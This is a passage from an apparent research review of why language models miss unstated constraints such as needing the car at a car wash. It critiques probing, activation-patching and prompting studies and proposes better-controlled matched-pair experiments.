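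The symmetry condition doesn't help decide between these explanations. Li, Krishnan and Padman describe the test in two ways. The first trains a probe only on constraint-present questions, which can't work as stated because a classifier needs examples of both classes. The second compares the probe's accuracy on the two halves of a balanced set. A probe that relies on wording could easily pass this version, since the same difference in wording identifies both the constraint-present and constraint-removed questions.

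### A correlation that is hard to interpret

The routing test compares how strongly the hidden state points towards "constraint present" along the probe's direction with how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the questions in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was weak, which Li, Krishnan and Padman take as a sign that the model's decision hardly uses what the probe finds.

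The correct answer changes between versions, from driving to wash the car to walking to buy the gift card. This is a problem if the correlation covers both versions. A model that used the constraint perfectly would strongly prefer the correct answer both times, while the probe's reading would be high for one version and low for the other, so the correlation would be close to zero. A model that always said "drive" would have a much higher correlation, because its preference for the correct answer would be positive when the constraint applies and negative when it doesn't.

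The test would make sense if the researchers had scored the constraint-respecting action in both versions. But then Qwen3-14B's average scores before patching, +1.40 with the constraint and +1.66 without it, would mean that it favoured driving slightly more when the car wasn't needed. That is hard to reconcile with its written answers, which were correct for 76.5% of the constraint-removed questions. On either reading, 0.125 is poor evidence that a represented constraint doesn't affect the decision. The pass mark also doesn't clearly separate the models, since the correlation in GPT-OSS-20B reaches 0.302 at its best layer.

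### What the patch carried over

The patched state in Qwen3-14B came from a prompt that states the constraint, so the patching result shows that the later layers can use a constraint once the model has read it. The model's written answers also suggest this, since stating the constraint raised accuracy from 76.2% to 94.4%, while adding the neutral sentence lowered it to 69.4%. The claim that the model "knows but doesn't use" the constraint requires that it infer the constraint when the prompt doesn't state it, and neither result shows this.

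"Repair" also suggests that wrong answers became right. The +6.38 is an average over all 100 scenarios, and the average already favoured the correct answer before patching, so some of the increase must have come from answers that were already correct. The share of wrong answers that patching corrected would be a better measure.

The patch may also have copied a decision instead of the constraint, since the patched state may already have favoured "drive" by layer 27. The constraint-removed questions are the best evidence against this. A copied "drive" should have shifted the answer to the gift card question towards driving about as much as it did for the original question, but the average effect was only 0.84 nats. Later layers still have access to the rest of the recipient's question, so the patched information may have had little effect once they combined it with the goal of buying a gift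 card.

This argument is reasonable, but I would give it more weight if the paired questions differed only in the goal. If some rewrites also changed the options, a copied preference for "drive" would have had little effect on the answer. An average of −0.84 could also hide large effects in opposite directions, and even the average effect cut the odds of the correct answer from about 5 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Li, Krishnan and Padman mention a control that shuffles the patched states between scenarios but give no results for it. If a state from a question about moving a couch helped just as much with the car wash question, the patch would be making the model more cautious in general.

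The small effect on constraint-removed questions also suggests that the probe and the patch may involve different information. The probe is meant to detect a signal that the constraint applies to the question being asked. Copying that signal into the gift card question should make the model behave as though the car were needed, so the patch should fail the repair test. A patch that passes probably carries something else, such as the general fact that washing a car requires the car.

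### Why patching did nothing in GPT-OSS-20B

Li, Krishnan and Padman call GPT-OSS-20B the textbook case of a routing failure because a probe can read the constraint but patching has no effect. But their definition of a routing failure requires the model to pass the repair test, so Qwen3-14B fits it better.

The missing effect also has a simpler explanation. Overwriting the final token's state at layer 20 leaves only a few layers in which the recipient's question can influence the output, so the result should resemble the output for the prompt that states the constraint. A change of −0.07 nats suggests that, at this point, the model's preference between the two answers was about the same whether or not the prompt stated the constraint.

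Yet stating the constraint raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's written answers from 76.5% to 94.1%, so the constraint probably takes effect after the end of the prompt. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the end of the prompt may be too early to find a decision. Its unpatched preferences at that point were close to even, at +0.49 and +0.05 nats.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the same model makes a decision. The model moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points to force a choice of move. On average, the model gave its eventual move a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. If the model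 handles the car wash question in the same way, the patch was applied in the wrong place.

The claim about other models has even less support. Li, Krishnan and Padman write that seven models that over-apply constraints share the same internal pattern, but they examined the hidden states of only these two models, neither of which is among the seven.

### Patching one site at a time

Even a well-placed patch supports only limited conclusions. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) asked which explanations an experiment can rule out if it patches only one component at a time.

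Suppose that one component carries a signal *a* for "the car must come along" and a later component carries a signal *b* for "this is a short walk". The second depends partly on the first, so that normally b = ma + c. If a researcher patches the first component, the second recomputes and the two values stay on that line. If the researcher patches the second, the first keeps its original value, a₀. Now add this term to the model's decision, with any strength λ:

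λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

When the researcher patches only one component, the other component's factor is zero, so neither experiment can detect the term. The term makes the effect of distance depend on the constraint, which distinguishes a constraint that overrides distance from one that only competes with it.

The number of undetectable terms grows quickly with the number of components. With two components, a polynomial of degree three has 10 coefficients, and single patches can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% of the possibilities untested. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and single patches can determine at most 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4% untested.

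These proofs assume that each component responds along a straight line. Real networks don't behave so neatly, and in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single patches were never completely blind to an interaction of this kind. In 171 of the runs, however, the interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both components together. They suggest measuring whether one component's effect survives a change in the other:

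[y(A changed, B changed) − y(A changed, B held)] − [y(A original, B changed) − y(A original, B held)]

Here y is the model's preference between two answers, and a result near zero means that B has the same effect either way. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, B's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, a result Kadu and colleagues regard as exploratory. A single patch can therefore give a reliable answer, but researchers need the second pair of measurements to know when it does.

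In the car wash example, a researcher could patch the goal and the distance separately and together. If the constraint overrides distance, changing the distance should affect the answer much less when the goal is to wash the car.

### Grids that models represent but struggle to use

Artificial tasks provide clearer evidence that a model can represent something without using it, because the researchers decide what there is to represent. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned ordinary words at random to the squares of a grid. They gave models a long list of words produced by stepping from one square to the next. As the list grew, the hidden states for words on neighbouring squares moved closer together, until the arrangement of the hidden states resembled the grid.

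The models then saw examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The four open-weight models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo 2, scored about 40% at best on the grids where they did well. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

The researchers call a representation *inert* for a task if it is readable but has no causal effect on the response. As evidence, they found that the grid was less clear in the hidden states when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule. A simpler test supported the same conclusion. Models usually named a valid next word if they continued the list directly, but struggled if the list was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, even though the grid was about equally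 clear in both cases.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the models' hidden states, so the models may have failed either to represent the grid or to use it. When asked to describe the arrangement, the Gemini models often, but not always, identified a grid of the right size.

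Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) soon replied with *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, which showed that models can be prompted to use such representations. They put complete worked problems before the question. Each problem had its own list of words, with the words in different places, so a model couldn't copy the answer. Performance improved in nine models from seven families.

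Probes on three Qwen3 models were used to test whether the worked problems had made the grid clearer in the hidden states. Each probe was scored by *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring squares above a randomly chosen pair that are not neighbours. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was almost the same with 32 worked problems as with none, although the hidden states represented the grid along largely different directions.

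The models did use the grid more when the prompt included worked problems. The researchers erased the directions that carried the grid and measured how much more damage this did than erasing the same number of unrelated directions. The difference was larger with worked problems. A probe can therefore give the same results for two models that differ in how much they rely on the information it detects. Matsutani and colleagues note that greater use of the grid explains only part of the improvement, since the models may also have learned to eliminate some of the candidate answers.

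Erasing a representation is a more direct test of whether the model uses it than the correlation in the car wash study. If a model answers "drive" because it represents the need to bring the car, erasing that representation should make that answer less likely, and erasing an unrelated direction should not.

### When actions don't follow decoded beliefs

Studies of agents, models that choose actions in an environment, ask whether the action suits what the model represents. Okcu and colleagues trained probes to estimate where GPT-OSS-20B was on the grid, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated from its choices how much it valued each situation. Their *belief–action gap* is the value lost by the chosen move, a, compared with the best move available:

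R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Here g(s, a) is the value of the situation reached by making move a in state s, and E averages over the states that are likely according to the probes. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model's reasoning to 0.268 after it.

The probes became less accurate over the same period. On states they hadn't seen in training, they identified the exact location in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, so the better agreement between beliefs and actions didn't come from a clearer internal map. The gap also depends on the estimated values, which predicted only 29.2% of unseen choices before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Because the gap is calculated by comparing a choice with two rough estimates, its size doesn't mean much. Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the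 model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway.

Changing the hidden states had little effect on the model's choices. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole state over the last dozen tokens of reasoning redirected the choice in 20.8% of cases. Changing the text had a much larger effect. Adding one sentence that said the model's second choice was correct made it switch in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. Okcu and colleagues caution that failed steering doesn't prove the information is unused.

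*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a larger gap. Models including Llama 3.1 70B played repeated games against an opponent whose strategy they had to infer. A probe read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the models' hidden states. Playing the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement.

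They also trained a predictor as simple as the probe on the information in the prompt, a check that the car wash study lacks. For some hidden facts, such as the opponent's type, this predictor stayed near chance while the probe did not, so the model must have computed something that the predictor could not. For the opponent's strategy, the predictor came close to the probe, because the strategy is roughly how often the opponent has chosen each action. The 95% result concerns the strategy, so although it shows that the models played worse than the evidence allowed, the "belief" they didn't use may have been little more than a tally of the opponent's actions.

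Some of the lost payoff may be unrelated to the model's beliefs about its opponent. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. This is true of about half of two-action games if payoffs are independent and random. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game is ignoring the payoffs, regardless of what it believes about the opponent.

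*Interpretability without Actionability* (2026) found that probes could distinguish hazardous clinical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model reported the hazard in only 45.1% of hazardous cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures how well cases are ranked, while the model's reports also depend on its threshold for reporting a hazard. With a high enough threshold, a model that ranked every case perfectly could still report fewer than half of the hazards. A fairer comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model, then count the hazards each one caught.

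### A more decisive experiment

The car wash study could be repeated on CORE-100, and Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest probing and patching on such pairs as a next step. But even a minimal edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", could let a probe learn which word goes with which answer. To prevent this, each word should appear with both answers.

Two cars are enough. The person asking has a red car and a blue car, one at home and one at a car wash 50 metres away:

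| | Red car at home, blue car at the car wash | Blue car at home, red car at the car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to wash the red car | Drive | Walk |
| Wants to wash the blue car | Walk | Drive |

The two questions in each row contain the same words in a different order, so a classifier that counts words can't beat 50%. A model in which the goal and the locations each shift the score by a fixed amount can't get all four cells right either, because the two "drive" scores would have the same sum as the two "walk" scores. The questions state where the cars are, but not that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there.

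Researchers would train a probe on questions like these and test it on other objects, such as a bicycle that needs repair, and then on other kinds of constraint, such as a sofa that is too heavy to carry. If the probe transfers to the bicycle but not to the sofa, that would suggest that the model represents the need to bring an object along, not a general signal that something rules out the easy option. Researchers should run the same tests on classifiers trained on the words and on the word vectors before the first layer. CORE-100 has only 16 presence scenarios, and on 32 questions a probe with no real signal would often score around 60% by chance, so the researchers would need to write many more.

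The patched states should come from questions that the model answers correctly without being told the constraint. The recipient should be a question where respecting the same constraint calls for a different action, so that the test can distinguish a constraint from a copied decision. Suppose someone wants a shop two kilometres away to repair their bicycle's flat tyre, and asks whether to walk or take a bus that doesn't carry bicycles. The person should walk and push the bicycle, but a model that overlooks the need to bring it will recommend the bus. If a state from the car question encodes "the object has to come along", patching it in should favour walking. If the state encodes "drive" or "don't walk", patching it in should have no effect or favour the bus.

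The opposite patch, from a question where nothing needs to come along, should make a model that had correctly said "walk" more likely to recommend the bus. Patching in shuffled states would test whether patching just pushes the model towards caution in general. Erasing the probe's direction would test whether the model's own correct answers depend on it. For a model that reasons in writing, these tests should cover several points in the reasoning as well as the end of the prompt.

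If patching from a prompt that leaves the constraint unstated has no effect, a further control would be to patch from a prompt that states it, at the same layer and token. If that also fails, the patch is probably in the wrong place. If it works, the model can use the constraint there but did not represent it there when the prompt left it unstated. The case that the model represents the constraint but doesn't use it would be strongest if the probe transferred to new objects even on questions the model got wrong, and if erasing the representation it detected left those answers unchanged while strengthening it corrected them.

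## Do better prompts, longer reasoning or newer models remove the failure?

The right fix for the car wash error depends on its cause. If the error is a lapse in an ability that models have, more capable models should make it less often. If models have learned the hidden constraint but fail to apply it, a reminder to check what the goal requires should be enough. If the error comes from the training text, models need different training. If models rely on surface cues, a new model or prompt should mostly change how much weight each cue gets, which would correct some answers and make others wrong.

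### From February to July 2026

Wunderlich gave 53 models the car wash question with no other instructions and asked each to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. On the first run, 11 models chose driving, according to felix089's Hacker News post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. Only five of those 11 chose driving in all ten later runs. GPT-5 chose driving in seven of the ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did, nor did any Llama or Mistral model.

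Opper, which published the test, also released the raw answers. Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly chose walking all ten times, but three times it added that the user would have to drive the car to the car wash anyway. It recommended walking for an initial trip to look around or pay, which the question doesn't mention.

Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* is a later open poll of 35 models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It counts 22 models for walking and 12 for driving. The mix of models differs from February's, so the totals don't measure progress. It is more useful to compare versions of the same model:

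| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Walk in all ten February runs |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Walk in the open poll |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Drive in all ten February runs and in the open poll |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Walk in the open poll |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Drive in a separate poll |
| GPT-5 | Drive in seven of ten February runs |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Walk in all ten February runs and in the open poll |
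| GPT-5.4 | Walk in the open poll |
| GPT-5.5 | Drive in the open poll |

Claude Opus 4.8's answer comes from Opper's *I want to wash my car*, which polled only that model. Each poll result is a single answer, and GPT-5's mixed results show that one answer proves little. The format also matters. GPT-5.2 chose driving in another Opper poll, where six models picked from fixed options, and GPT-5.4 argued for driving in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*.

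Some of the later correct answers may come more from a web search than from reasoning about the car. In the open poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro called the question the "car wash test" and cited pages about it. In another Opper poll, one answer's reasons for driving included the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test.

Scenarios that never went viral are a better guide, and newer models often do better on them, but not always. On the presence constraints in HOB, the 500-prompt benchmark by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was right 54.4% of the time and the newer, slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B was right 78.3% of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, slightly below GPT-5.2's 63.3%. On CORE-100, the later set of closely matched pairs, DeepSeek R1 respected 85% of presence constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro respected 96%.

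Li, Zhang and colleagues collected the CORE-100 answers in July 2026. The leading public models in December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) are newer and stronger than the models in these comparisons, so the figures above may understate what the best models can now do.

### Writing down the task first

Jo began studying the question after InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" when other assistants said "walk". InterviewMate's instructions had several layers, and Jo wanted to know which one caused the different answer. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a 100-metre version of the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

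| Instructions | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user | 6 |
| Adviser, with the STAR method | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with background notes | 20 |

The facts included that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. STAR is a method for answering interview questions by describing the Situation, Task, Action and Result in turn. STAR gave the model no information about the car, but it helped much more than the facts did.

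Jo attributes this to the Task step. In all 17 right answers under STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, it can easily conclude that the person should drive.

This fits the view that models know the constraint but don't apply it. But Jo didn't test a plain instruction to reason before answering, which might have worked just as well. A model that already leans towards driving may also be more likely to mention the car in its Task line, so the wording could be a result of that leaning rather than a cause of the answer. Researchers could test this by writing the Task line themselves, mentioning the car in half the trials and only the person in the other half.

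Jo also credits the facts with a gain of 10 percentage points over STAR, which is two answers, and the background notes with another 5, which is one answer. If the extra layers did nothing, even the full difference between 17 and 20 correct answers would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

### The same method in a longer prompt

In Jo's follow-up study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 20 trials with a ten-line prompt built around STAR, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo then put the same four steps inside InterviewMate's working prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With that prompt, the model chose driving in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

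According to Jo, the longer prompt made the model state its conclusion before it reasoned. In one reply, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to get there and ended by recommending driving. Jo blames two instructions, "Lead with specifics" and "Point first". However, "Point first" doesn't appear in the published prompt, and "Lead with specifics" is followed by "not generalities", so it doesn't clearly ask for the conclusion first.

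The striking reply came from a separate manual test. In the scored trials, Jo's phrase search found the constraint in only seven of the 40 answers. If the model had answered too early and then reasoned well, the constraint should have appeared later in the answer, as it did in the manual test. Its absence from the other 33 suggests that the model usually skipped the STAR steps or cut them short. The published prompt sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps.

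The longer prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, so it differed from the short one in length, role, word limit and style at once. Running the short prompt with only one added instruction, to answer first, would test Jo's explanation directly. Jo suggests trying prompts of intermediate length and moving the STAR steps to different places.

Neither study included a question about the gift card. STAR may have led the model to take account of the car, or it may just have made "drive" more likely for any errand.

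### Twelve comparisons on matched pairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. In separate prompts, they asked the model to think step by step, to "list the necessary conditions", and to break the goal down into steps or resources. The table gives the change in selectivity, which rises only if the model gets better at telling the two versions apart.

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
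|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

After a correction for making 12 comparisons, only the gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 was statistically significant. Half of the changes were negative.

Each of the three prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the constraint-present questions by only 0.4 percentage points, so nearly all of its failures on them remained. GPT-5.4 could have gained the most from a reminder, because nearly all the constraints it missed were presence constraints.

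Stating the constraint outright worked much better, bringing all ten models in the main test to between 95% and 100%. An irrelevant clause of similar length made little difference. The models could use the constraint when the question supplied it, but a general instruction to look for conditions didn't lead GPT-5.4 to supply it. Stating the constraint has limited practical use, though, because a user who knows which one to state hardly needs the model's advice.

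However, the answer format may have weakened the prompts, because each reply had to give the choice on its first line. A model that didn't reason privately first would have had to choose before listing any conditions, and Jo blames that order for the failures in the longer prompt.

The results on HOB, where models answered freely, fit this explanation. With the prompt to list conditions, the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times rose from 71.8% to 82.4% when the constraint was present and from 58.9% to 70.9% when it was removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues say that paired scoring makes most such gains disappear, but here both versions improved, so something else must explain why the gain didn't carry over to CORE-100. HOB's looser pairs and less reliable grading could also explain the difference. Running the same prompts on CORE-100 with the choice on the last line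 would help show why the results differ.

A single overall score can mislead. The same prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's score on all of HOB from 51.2% to 57.8% but lowered its score on the constraint-present questions from 66.9% to 57.0%. The prompt had made the model less cautious without making it better at noticing constraints.

### Two studies that disagree

In an earlier study, Li, Krishnan and Padman, three of the researchers behind CORE-100, tried the same three strategies on ten models, along with a fourth that asked the model to imagine the most prominent object or place missing. Accuracy on the constraint-removed questions fell in all 40 combinations of model and strategy, by between 28 and 65 percentage points. Four of the models were also tested with prompts on CORE-100. The table gives the range across the three strategies.

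| Model | Rise in over-application, earlier study | Rise in over-application, CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 to 40 points | −3 to +1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 to 48 points | 0 to +5 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53 to 57 points | −1 to +4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 to 64 points | −1 to 0 points |

The two studies used different questions and answer formats, but another experiment in the earlier study suggests that their results differ because of the grading. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave four models nominal reasoning budgets of 256 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy on constraint-removed questions fell sharply at every budget. For DeepSeek R1, it fell from 76% to between 17% and 20%.

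DeepSeek R1, however, has no budget setting, so the budgets that the researchers requested and recorded had no effect on it. Those runs should therefore have roughly repeated the original one, and on the constraint-present questions they did, with accuracy of 83% to 86% compared with 85% before. Because the experiment didn't change R1's reasoning, more reasoning can't explain a collapse in that model.

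A language model, Qwen3-32B, graded all the answers. If its notes for the later runs described the constraint as present even where an edit had removed it, it would probably have marked correct answers wrong, as GPT-5.4 did in the grading check on CORE-100. That would explain why scores collapsed on one version of the questions and barely changed on the other. Grading errors are therefore the most likely explanation, though this is unproven. A program that read only the recommendation in each stored answer could confirm or rule out this explanation.

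Two other details weaken the experiment. The results list an impossible accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6 at the largest token budget. Anthropic's minimum budget was 1,024 tokens, so the two smallest budgets for that model were the same.

Li, Krishnan and Padman's account of how the prompts do harm is also doubtful. They argue that prompts make a model mention the constraint whether or not it applies. But they counted a mention whenever an answer shared at least two content words with a description of the constraint. If the description were "the car must be at the car wash", the answer "Walk to the car wash" would count as a mention.

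The budget experiment therefore gives little reason to think that longer reasoning causes over-application. CORE-100 didn't vary the amount of reasoning. Opper's open poll offers weak evidence that reasoning helps. Two xAI models in the poll, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.1 Fast, chose driving with reasoning and walking without it. However, each version answered only once, and the question was already famous.

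### Warnings about impossible tasks

Wu and colleagues had more success with prompts on SaliTrap, their set of requests that nobody could carry out. They tried three short instructions on two models. One told the model to check first whether the task was feasible, one required an explicit verdict before the model continued, and one warned that the request might contain an impossible premise. All three helped both models avoid more traps, and the gains were largest where the model had done worst without them. The instruction to check worked best and the required verdict worked least well, perhaps because models wrote the verdict as a formality and then carried on.

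Because SaliTrap contains only impossible requests, some of these gains may come from models refusing more readily. Wu and colleagues show that the gain from an instruction equals the share of responses it corrects minus the share it makes wrong, but with only impossible requests, this calculation doesn't measure needless refusals. To measure those, they would need to test the same instructions on possible tasks.

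On CORE-100, the prompt to imagine something missing changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the constraint-present questions by only 0.3 percentage points, but it raised over-application on the constraint-removed questions by 31 points. A test with only constraint-present questions would have missed that increase.

Feasibility checks may also help less with the car wash question, because a model would need to check its own recommendation as well as the request.

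### Training and clarifying questions

Unlike prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model itself. Li, Krishnan and Padman list both as untested remedies. They also suggest training a small component to decide, for each question, whether to strengthen the constraint in the model's hidden states. Jo cites related work on ImpRIF (2026), a framework for following complex instructions. That work found that models easily overlook key constraints when they fail to parse implicit premises. Unstated premises are therefore a sensible target for training, but better performance on complex instructions wouldn't by itself show that a model notices the missing car.

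Training would need both versions of each question, or it might only teach the model to be cautious. If a model gets one point for each right answer and sees equal numbers of both versions, its average reward is its balanced accuracy. A model that always makes the same choice would then average only 0.5.

Models might also avoid the failure by asking a question when they are unsure. The forced-choice tests don't allow this, and Jo scored answers only on whether they recommended walking or driving. But a model has to notice that the car matters before it can ask where the car is. In Opper's open poll, the models that recommended walking often listed exceptions, which suggest what they might have asked about. GPT-5.2 mentioned limited mobility, severe weather, heavy items and an unsafe route. GPT-5 Mini's list of reasons to drive included the possibility that the car couldn't be driven.

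In the same poll, Gemini 3 Flash recommended driving unless the person only wanted to buy supplies or book an appointment. This answer covers the likely meaning and the main exceptions.

### A learned answer or a general ability

As the car wash question spreads through training data and search results, more models will get it right whether or not they have become better at noticing hidden constraints. Questions that resemble it but have the opposite answer would help to show whether this ability has improved, as would questions with the same structure but no car, short walk or choice of transport.

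| Question | A model that has learned "drive" | A model that works out what the goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the car at a car wash 50 metres away: walk or drive? | Drive (right) | Drive (right) |
| Collect the car from a car wash 50 metres away: walk or drive? | Drive (wrong) | Walk (right) |
| Get a laptop repaired next door, when the laptop is at the office: go next door or to the office first? | The learned answer doesn't apply | Office first (right) |

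The laptop question also needs a paired version in which the person only wants to ask what a repair would cost, so going straight next door is the better choice. A model that always recommends the longer trip would get this version wrong.

Researchers could put many such questions to older and newer models from the same developer, with web search off and the questions kept private. If the newer models improved only on the car wash question, they probably learned that particular puzzle. If they improved about as much on unfamiliar pairs, including the versions where the constraint doesn't apply, that would be good evidence for a more general ability. The same comparison would show whether a prompt like STAR helps beyond the question Jo tested it on.
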